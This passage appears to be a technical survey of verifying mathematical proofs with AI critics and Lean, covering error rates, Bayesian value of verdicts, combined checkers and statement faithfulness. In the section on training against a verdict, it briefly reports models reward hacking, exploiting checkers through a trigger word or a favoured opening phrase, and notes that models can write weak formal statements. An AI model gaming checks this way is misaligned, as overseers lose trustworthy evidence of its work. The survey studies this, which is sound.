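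| Proofs | Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4 alone | 8/197 (4.1%) | 33/153 (21.6%) |
| Olympiad | With Lean evidence | 8/197 (4.1%) | 14/153 (9.2%) |
| University | GPT-5.4 alone | 4/70 (5.7%) | 22/130 (16.9%) |
| University | With Lean evidence | 6/70 (8.6%) | 9/130 (6.9%) |

Here, Lean accepted valid proofs that the critic had wrongly rejected, but it did not reduce false acceptance. The critic already accepted few flawed proofs, perhaps because GPT-4o is an old model whose mistakes are easy for GPT-5.4 to spot. The critic may also have been so strict because it was instructed to treat any unjustified claim as an error.

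The improvement seems to come from the checks rather than the extra reading. On the Olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 judged 88.3% correctly by itself, 88.0% with small steps but no Lean or arithmetic checks, and 93.7% with the full system. On the university proofs, neither a vote of five readings nor two critics with an adjudicator did better than a single reading.

Lean evidence helped only when the system screened it. When Wang and colleagues loosened or removed the faithfulness check, accuracy on the Olympiad proofs fell to 86.3%, below that of the critic alone. Lean had proved statements that differed from the proof's claims, and the critic accepted them as evidence. Yet the faithfulness check was itself poor at catching unfaithful statements. Two experts reviewed 135 of its decisions and found that it had passed 13 of 20 unfaithful statements and blocked 10 of 115 faithful ones. With only 20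 unfaithful statements, the true rate of false acceptance could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%, but even the low end is high for a check meant to keep out bad evidence.

### Seven refuted statements that a judge called faithful

Critics also judge whether a Lean statement is faithful to its source, and the kernel can sometimes contradict them. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran automatic probes on 1,527 Lean statements already labelled faithful or unfaithful. One probe looks for a counterexample, and another, a vacuity check, looks for hypotheses that contradict each other. The team also asked Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, to judge each statement.

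The probes found a counterexample or a contradiction in 47 statements. Of these, 45 were labeled "unfaithful", about 5% of all the unfaithful statements. The judge caught 87% of the unfaithful statements but also flagged about 20% of the faithful ones. Most unfaithful statements are true and consistent but do not match the source, which probes cannot detect from the Lean text alone.

The judge's verdict matched the kernel's on 40 of the 47 statements, and the judge labeled the other seven faithful. The human label matches the kernel's verdict on five of those seven and the judge's on the other two.

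Both of those statements formalize an exercise from Ireland and Rosen's textbook on number theory, which says that if n is not prime, then n divides (n − 1)!, except when n = 4. The Lean versions allow n = 0. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so (0 − 1)! becomes 0! = 1, which 0 does not divide. The Lean statements are therefore false, although the exercise is true for the positive numbers it was meant to cover. A false statement cannot mean the same as a true one, so the kernel was right again. Both the judge and the human annotator had missed the case n = 0.

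The kernel was thus right in all seven disputes, but letting its evidence override the judge's verdict raised accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.7% by the original labels. Adding the evidence to the judge's prompt did not help.

A refutation also settles the question only when the source statement is true. In the test data of Mei and Douglas, for example, the source's bound on power series was false.

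### Checking a judge's reasons in Lean

When a judge explains a rejection, the explanation may contain a claim that Lean can test. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 graded Lean translations of 227 university-level statements. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the translations. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled.

One source statement is that the permutations (1 2) and (1 2 3) generate every permutation of three objects. GPT-6 Astra wrote (1 2 3) as a product of two swaps. GPT-5.2 took marks off on the grounds that this product is the inverse of (1 2 3) in Mathlib. Lean computed the product and got (1 2 3). The objection would have been weak even if true, since a permutation and its inverse generate the same group.

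Reviewers judged that nine rejections rested on a mathematically wrong reason like this one. Lean refuted four of these reasons but could not decide the other five. Three of the five were about whether a Lean definition matches the textbook's, which Lean cannot check, and deciding the other two required a theorem about Riemann integrals that Mathlib lacks. The four refutations show that the stated reasons were wrong, but the translations might still have other faults.

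Lean also exposed inconsistent grading. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 rejected one model's translation and accepted an essentially identical one from the other model. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of the ten. One pair was identical character for character but got grades of 10 and 2. Any two true theorems are logically equivalent, since one can prove each and ignore the other, so the team required each direction of the equivalence proof to use its hypothesis.

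An equivalence proof doesn't show which of the two grades was right. To decide that, Zhang and colleagues relied on a review by Claude Opus 5.5, working with Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol. The reviewers attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to the translation. They attributed 32 to GPT-5.2, 11 to a defect in the source statement, and 7 to a mixture of the two. These results call for caution because Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own translations. In a test on 69 earlier rejections with human labels, the same kind of review found 47 of 57 real errors, missing about one in six. Adjusting for that miss rate would add only about one error to the four.

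GPT-5.2 had looked much more accurate when it graded an older agent, where people confirmed 53 of its 64 rejections. The newer models probably made far fewer errors, so a larger share of GPT-5.2's rejections were wrong.

Some of the disputed translations have no correct grade. One source contains the claim that if X is a Hausdorff space (one in which any two distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods), then two continuous functions from X to Y that agree on a dense subset of X are equal. This is a mistake, because Y is the space that must be Hausdorff. Both newer models copied the mistake into their translations, and GPT-5.2 gave one translation 4 and the other 10.

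### Who decides what is right?

Each of these comparisons needs a standard of truth, and every available standard is sometimes wrong. The human reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study accepted a translation that omitted the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false. They also accepted one that required a group to have the same structure as something that is never a group. Lean showed that both translations were wrong.

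Reviewers also disagree with each other. One source statement is that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions in the Lean translation but does not contain the identity. Three reviewers scored the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues count it as unfaithful because most reviewers scored it below 9. Che and colleagues, who reused scores from the same study, average them and keep only statements with a mean of at least 8 or at most 5, which would exclude this one.

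When there are few invalid cases, the label given to a single disputed case can greatly change the false acceptance rate. In one audit, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together judged 53 translations that compiled. Measured against the majority label from human reviewers, they accepted 2 of 6 unfaithful translations (33%) and rejected 3 of 47 faithful ones. One of the two false acceptances counts as an error only if a statement must say that a map preserves products even when the map's type already guarantees it. If that translation is labelled faithful, the false acceptance rate falls to 1/5, or 20%. A different translation, which both models and most reviewers accepted, was later found in Lean to assume too much. If only that label changes, the rate rises to 3/7, or 43%.

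Mechanical evidence can be wrong. Mei and Douglas traced four false alarms from their numerical check to mistakes in connecting it to another Lean project's definitions. Expert labels may also follow a standard other than validity. Guo and colleagues' system rejected 15 of 56 proofs labeled correct, but those labels followed a course rubric.

Differences in convention can also look like errors. As Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues continued to train one critic on their labels, it flagged an earlier step than the human annotators did in a growing number of solutions, from 158 to 236 and then 379. They suspect the critic was following the stricter standard of its training labels, but they have not examined those early flags, so some may be plain mistakes.

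Even rare labelling errors can distort a false acceptance rate. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4% between graders in mathematics competitions that mark solutions simply as right or wrong. If two graders err equally often and independently, each must be wrong about 5% of the time. Now suppose that one such grader labels 900 valid and 100 invalid proofs, and that a perfect critic then judges them:

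| Expert label | Truly valid | Truly invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 855 | 5 | 860 |
| Invalid | 45 | 95 | 140 |

The critic passes all 900 valid proofs, including the 45 that the grader wrongly failed. Its measured false acceptance rate is therefore 45/140, or 32%, although it has made no mistakes. Its measured false rejection rate is 5/860, or 0.6%. Joint review of doubtful cases, as in Wang and colleagues' study, should produce more accurate labels than these, but when a benchmark has few invalid proofs, wrongly failed valid proofs can still inflate the measured false acceptance rate.

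Having experts reread the disputed cases helps. When Mei and Douglas did this for three supposedly wrong statements that their method had accepted, they concluded that two were correct. But rereading only the disputed cases can only lower a critic's error count, because nobody rechecks the proofs on which the critic and the label agree. If both missed the same flaw, the critic's verdict still counts as correct.

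## What a verdict is worth, alone and in combination

Even perfect labels would give only a checking method's error rates. The probability that an accepted proof is valid depends on those rates and on what fraction of the proofs the method checked were valid.

### From error rates to the chance that a proof is valid

As before, p is the share of proofs that are valid, A the false acceptance rate and R the false rejection rate. Valid proofs that pass make up a share p(1 − R) of all proofs, and invalid proofs that pass make up a share (1 − p)A. The chance that an accepted proof is valid is therefore

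P(valid | accepted) = p(1 − R) / [p(1 − R) + (1 − p)A].

This is Bayes' rule. To see what it implies, take a critic with A = 15% and R = 15%, and a formal pipeline with A = 1% and R = 30%, counting unresolved proofs as rejections. These rates are illustrative. The critic's are close to what Claude Fable 5.1's balanced accuracy would imply if its two rates were equal, and the pipeline's 30% is near LeanSide's 27%, but neither pair is a measurement. Each row of the table starts from 1,000 proofs:

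| Method | Valid proofs | Valid and accepted | Invalid and accepted | Chance that an accepted proof is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 500 | 425 | 75 | 85.0% |
| Formal pipeline | 500 | 350 | 5 | 98.6% |
| Critic | 20 | 17 | 147 | 10.4% |
| Formal pipeline | 20 | 14 | 9.8 | 58.8% |

The two methods have almost the same balanced accuracy, 85% and 84.5%. But when only 2% of the proofs are valid, nine in ten of the critic's acceptances are wrong, compared with four in ten of the pipeline's.

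When valid proofs are rare, the false acceptance rate matters far more than the false rejection rate. Eliminating the critic's false rejections would raise the share of its accepted proofs that are valid from 10.4% to only 12.0%, while halving its false acceptances would raise that share to 18.8%. The pipeline's advantage therefore depends on its 1% false acceptance rate, which is optimistic if the faithfulness check is weak. If that rate were 5%, the valid share of the pipeline's accepted proofs would fall from 58.8% to 22.2%.

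The critic's rejections are more reliable than the pipeline's, though its acceptances are less reliable. If half the proofs are valid, 15% of those the critic rejects are valid, compared with 23% of those the pipeline rejects.

### Choosing among many attempts

AI systems often make many attempts at a problem and submit one that passes a check. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often this works. Let s = p(1 − R) + (1 − p)A be the chance that a single attempt passes. If the attempts are independent, at least one of N passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. A passing attempt picked at random is valid with the probability given by Bayes' rule. So the chance of submitting a valid proof is

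[p(1 − R)/s] · [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at the first. With p = 2% and the illustrative rates:

| Attempts | At least one is valid | Critic's choice is valid | Pipeline's choice is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.4% | 53.5% |

More attempts can make up for false rejections by supplying more valid proofs, but they also supply more invalid ones, so they can't make up for false acceptances.

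Real problems also differ in difficulty, which makes this worse. Llama-3-8B, a small model, solves problems in one set of 128 competition questions 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar reports 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Nearly every answer a critic accepts on those 44 is therefore wrong.

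A long run of rejections before the first acceptance is therefore a sign that the accepted proof may be invalid, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) argues. Suppose the illustrative pipeline accepts one attempt in ten on a problem. Bayes' rule implies that about 9% of the accepted proofs are invalid. If it accepts one in fifty, about 49% are invalid. If it accepts one in a hundred, false acceptances alone would explain every accepted proof.

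*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built around this asymmetry. It scored 30 of 42 points on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, without using a formal prover. Two versions of the model Nemotron-3-Ultra each judge a proof eight times, and the search stops only if all 16 judgments give full marks. A false acceptance ends the search on an invalid proof, whereas a false rejection only delays the search, because the rejected proof usually stays in the pool for the model to refine.

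The developers tested this rule on 300 proofs that a jury of three other models had graded. It accepted 1.1% of the invalid proofs and rejected 81.3% of the valid ones. Requiring only 14 of the 16 judgments to agree would have reduced false rejection to 59.4% but raised false acceptance to 17.0%.

### Training against a verdict

In the simple model from Gupta and Joshi's survey, random false acceptances and random false rejections have the same effect on training, and experiments roughly agree. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training runs on programming tasks with random errors added to the rewards. The best average test score was 0.896 with 5% false acceptance and 50% false rejection, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. These figures come from one random seed, and the paper warns against concluding from them that one kind of error is generally preferable. In another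 study that Gupta and Joshi survey, false acceptances did somewhat more damage.

False acceptances do much more harm when a model can learn to cause them, because training makes a trick more common when the checker accepts it. A model whose good proof is wrongly rejected may still earn its reward with another. In one experiment in the survey, a checker rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model trained with it got 0.6% of its problems right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. Another model learned to begin 94% of its outputs with "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve answers that opened that way.

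A low false acceptance rate at the start doesn't prevent this. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares a checker that accepts numbers slightly above or below the right answer with one that accepts errors on only one side. The second accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training with it went worse, apparently because it pushed the model steadily in one direction.

In a formal pipeline, the easiest thing to exploit is probably the statement, since a model that writes its own can make it weak.

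### When losing a valid proof costs more

False rejection is the worse error when valid proofs are rare, nobody looks at rejected ones again, and an expert reads everything that passes. A false acceptance then wastes some of the expert's time, while a false rejection may lose a discovery. Nie and colleagues calculate how many proofs the expert must read for each valid one found. This is the inverse of the chance that an accepted proof is valid:

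1 + (1 − p)A / [p(1 − R)].

With 2% of proofs valid, the expert reads 50 proofs for each valid one without a filter, 9.6 with the illustrative critic and 1.7 with the pipeline. But of 20 valid proofs, the critic keeps 17 and the pipeline only 14. Using the critic instead of the pipeline therefore means reading about 140 more proofs to find three more valid ones, or about 47 for each. The extra reading would be worthwhile if one of the three settled a famous conjecture, but not if they were all routine exercises.

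Better critics reduce the number of proofs an expert must read without rejecting more valid ones. At the rates given earlier for FirstProof-Eval, with false rejection held to 5% and 2% of proofs valid, an expert would read about 34 proofs for each valid one after voting and 23 after the two-stage method of Nie and colleagues. Training the second stage to recognize substantial errors would reduce this to about 20. Nie and colleagues also used their method as the critic in a system that helped resolve three conjectures related to the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Experts have confirmed those proofs.

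### Requiring both verdicts, or either

Suppose a critic with error rates A₁ and R₁ and a formal pipeline with error rates A₂ and R₂ judge the same proofs and err independently.

If both must accept, the formulas for a panel of critics carry over, with a separate pair of rates for each method:

false acceptance rate = A₁A₂,

false rejection rate = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂).

If either acceptance is enough, an invalid proof fails only when both reject it, and a valid proof fails only when both are wrong:

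false acceptance rate = 1 − (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂),

false rejection rate = R₁R₂.

The illustrative rates give:

| Rule | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accepted proofs that are valid, p = 50% | Accepted proofs that are valid, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 15% | 15% | 85.0% | 10.4% |
| Pipeline alone | 1% | 30% | 98.6% | 58.8% |
| Both must accept | 0.15% | 40.5% | 99.7% | 89.0% |
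| Either is enough | 15.9% | 4.5% | 85.8% | 10.9% |

Requiring both the pipeline and the critic to accept a proof makes an acceptance much more trustworthy, but it rejects two in five valid proofs. Requiring only one of them to accept hardly makes an acceptance more trustworthy, because the critic's false acceptances far outnumber the pipeline's. It does make rejections more reliable. If half the proofs were valid, only 5% of the rejected ones would be valid.

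Either rule loses information by reducing two verdicts to one. With p = 2%, a proof that only the pipeline accepts has a 20% chance of being valid, and one that only the critic accepts has a 3.4% chance. An expert with limited time should start with the proofs that only the pipeline accepts.

#### When both make the same mistake

The two methods' errors will not be independent if one model does part of both jobs. The broken proof about even numbers uses m for both a and b, and a critic might mistake the second m for a different number. The same model might then accept a Lean proof with separate m and n as faithful to it.

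Let D be the share of invalid proofs that fool both methods. If both must accept, the false acceptance rate is exactly D, and if either is enough, it is A₁ + A₂ − D. Independence means D = A₁A₂, but D can be as large as the smaller of the two rates. The table shows the effect of requiring both when 2% of proofs are valid and false rejections remain independent:

| Pipeline's false acceptances that also fool the critic | Combined false acceptance rate | Accepted proofs that are valid |
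|---|---|---|
| 15% (independent) | 0.15% | 89.0% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 70.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 54.8% |

In the last row, the combination does worse than the pipeline alone because the critic catches none of the pipeline's mistakes and rejects 15% of the valid proofs.

When both judges must accept a proof, fewer valid proofs are lost if the judges wrongly reject the same ones, as with panels of critics. When either acceptance is enough, this overlap raises the false rejection rate instead.

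The two Nemotron versions give a measured example, although both are critics. One falsely accepted 4.5% of the invalid proofs and the other 12.4%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same invalid proof 0.6% of the time, and the actual figure was 1.1%. They falsely rejected 69.1% and 64.2% of the valid proofs. If those errors were independent, at least one critic would reject 88.9% of the valid proofs, and the actual figure was 81.3%. Shared errors would produce both differences, but the 1.1% is based on just two proofs.

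One of those two lost a single point for a formality. The other got no points, because it relied on a false symmetry and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. It had received full marks in all 16 judgments and in eight more from a third version of the model. A formal pipeline with a faithful statement would have stopped this proof, because a false claim can't be proved in Lean. This is a good reason to combine a critic with Lean and not just with more critics, provided that whoever judges the statement doesn't miss the same errors as the critic.

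### Lean evidence for single steps

Requiring both the proof checker and the critic to accept a proof rejects many valid ones, because every failed translation counts as a rejection. FaithSieve, Wang and colleagues' system that reduced GPT-5.4's false rejections, avoids this by using Lean only as evidence about individual steps.

A model first turns the proof into a tree. Each node lists the current goal and the facts available at that point, and each branch is one inference. The Olympiad proofs averaged 15.6 inferences. The model scores each inference for suspicion, then focuses on the earliest suspicious one and up to six before it. It writes out exactly what each inference claims, such as that a list of cases covers every possibility. This keeps Lean from proving the final theorem by another route and missing the faulty step.

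The next stage translates the claim into Lean and has a model score its faithfulness:

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall match.

Each part runs from 0 to 1. If the premises match perfectly but the conclusion scores 0.25 and the overall match is 0.8, the result is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because the scores are multiplied, an entirely wrong conclusion makes the result 0 even if the premises match perfectly. A separate rule blocks any statement that reverses an implication or assumes what it should prove, however high its average.

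Lean then tries to prove claims that look right and to refute those that look wrong. The result is "passed", "refuted" or "inconclusive". A claim is inconclusive if it can't be translated, fails the faithfulness check or times out, and this doesn't count as evidence against the proof. The system rejects the proof at the first step with reliable evidence against it. If no step has such evidence, a model judges the proof using everything collected.

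One proof reached the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. FaithSieve kept both equations as hypotheses, and Lean proved that a is not 4/3. Wang and colleagues say the right value is 4/5, but that is also a mistake. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5, and Lean's refutation of 4/3 is still correct.

Without the faithfulness check, FaithSieve was less accurate than GPT-5.4 alone. Removing the division into small inferences lowered accuracy more, from 93.7% to 72.3% on the 350 Olympiad proofs. So Lean evidence made the critic less accurate when the evidence concerned the wrong statement or too large a step.

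The full system's gain came from fewer false rejections, as the error rates given earlier showed. Bayes' rule converts those rates into the value of a verdict, here assuming that half the proofs are valid:

| Proofs | Method | Accepted proofs that are valid | Rejected proofs that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4 alone | 95.1% | 81.6% |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 95.7% | 91.3% |
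| University | GPT-5.4 alone | 93.6% | 84.8% |
| University | FaithSieve | 91.6% | 93.0% |

Adding Lean made the critic's rejections more trustworthy but barely changed the trustworthiness of its acceptances, although a formal check usually guards against false acceptance. FaithSieve sends Lean mainly the steps that a model has already flagged as suspicious, so Lean can clear a wrongly flagged step more easily than it can expose an error in an unflagged one. In a human audit, the search for suspicious steps found the first error in 23 of 25 flawed proofs, so Lean had little chance of catching the other two.

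The faithfulness check is another weak point. In the audit described earlier, the experts found that the unfaithful statements the check passed had added assumptions, weakened the claim or made it trivial. All of these changes make a statement easier to prove.

FaithSieve also takes a lot of compute. It used about 125,000 tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per problem, 137 times as many as GPT-5.4 alone. Wang and colleagues tested whether repeated readings would work as well with the same compute, using a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 200 solutions to arithmetic and logic puzzles. A vote of 241 readings, which took about as much compute as FaithSieve, was right 53.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for FaithSieve.

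### What to do when a Lean proof fails

FaithSieve can treat a failed Lean proof as inconclusive. The system in *Magenta* must choose its next step after a failure, because it keeps working until Lean accepts an answer or its budget runs out.

One model solves a problem in ordinary language, and another writes a Lean statement that the proposed answer is correct. A "statement judge" checks that the Lean statement matches the problem and the proposed answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A prover then tries to turn the solution into a Lean proof. If the proof fails, an "error judge" uses the solution, the code and Lean's error message to classify the failure as a mathematical error or a syntax error. For a mathematical error, the first model solves the problem again. For a syntax error, the prover repairs the code and the solution stays the same. The error judge is instructed to treat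 ambiguous cases as problems with the code.

One problem asks how many functions from {1, …, 6} onto itself return every number to its starting place after six applications. The first model misread six as seven and answered 1, since only the identity would then work. The Lean statement correctly used six applications but included the wrong answer. The prover followed the solution and wrote a proof about seven applications, which didn't match the statement. The error judge attributed the failure to the mathematics. On the second attempt, the model counted the functions by type and got 396, and Lean accepted a proof of that answer.

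The error judge's mistakes mostly waste time. If it attributes a coding failure to the mathematics, the system discards a good solution and may have to find it again. The prover may keep trying to prove something false if the judge instead attributes a mathematical failure to the code. Neither mistake lets a wrong answer pass, as long as the Lean statement is faithful.

The statement judge's mistakes are more dangerous. When the developers removed the judge in a test on 30 competition problems, the system proved statements for 11 problems, and 5 of the answers were wrong. With the judge, it proved statements for 19, and all the answers were right. Three of the five bad statements weakened the goal or built the answer into it, one dropped an essential part of the problem, and one mistranslated the geometry. In the main experiments, with larger budgets, the system got all 93 problems right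 with each of four solving models.

These figures concern final answers. For the six problems of the 2026 Olympiad, which require proofs, the developers found that the written solution and the Lean proof could still differ. They added another model to compare the two and send incomplete solutions back. The system eventually solved all six problems, but a model again had to judge whether the written solution matched the Lean proof.

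### Should people grade statements or proofs?

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, thinks benchmarks such as *QEDBENCH* measure the wrong thing. The argument runs as follows:

1. People use critics because nobody can check every line of a long argument.
2. Once the argument is formal, Lean checks it reliably, "with no human and no 1,000 hours".
3. Given a faithful formal statement, AI agents can do the rest. The hard part is writing the statement.
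4. Lean can't determine whether the statement is the intended one, so judgment is needed there and nowhere else.

Benchmarks should therefore test whether a model can write the right formal theorem. An earlier post by Miranda, *Asking the Right Question* (2026), gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The proof takes hundreds of pages, but a person only has to check one short statement.

*QEDBENCH* has experts grade written proofs instead of formalizing them, because formalization takes so much expert labour that it would keep the dataset small, and because its developers wanted to assess the written proof itself. The graders marked where each error occurred, distinguished broken arguments from lapses in presentation, and gave full credit to valid proofs that took a different approach from the reference solution. Where possible, two experts graded each problem, and a third settled disagreements.

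Miranda is right if the goal is to find out whether a theorem is true, because a faithful statement and a sound kernel settle that question and a critic's opinion of the written proof adds little. The argument about effort is weaker. Lean's check takes little compute, but formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem took dozens of agents 11 days. Statements are also not always short, as the formal classification of finite simple groups shows.

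For the proofs in *QEDBENCH*, however, Miranda's method would test whether the theorem is true rather than whether the written argument proves it. Most of the problems come from textbooks and qualifying exams and ask for proofs of known results. As in the polynomial example, an agent could find its own Lean proof of a true theorem and pass every submitted proof of it, including those that the experts failed. The false acceptance rate for the written arguments would be close to 100%, so the method would not help a teacher, for example, who needs to know whether a student's argument works.

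Lean can help with that question if it checks the argument step by step, but each step then needs its own formal statement. FaithSieve averages 15.6 inferences per proof, so someone would have to make Miranda's judgment about faithfulness more than a dozen times for a typical proof.
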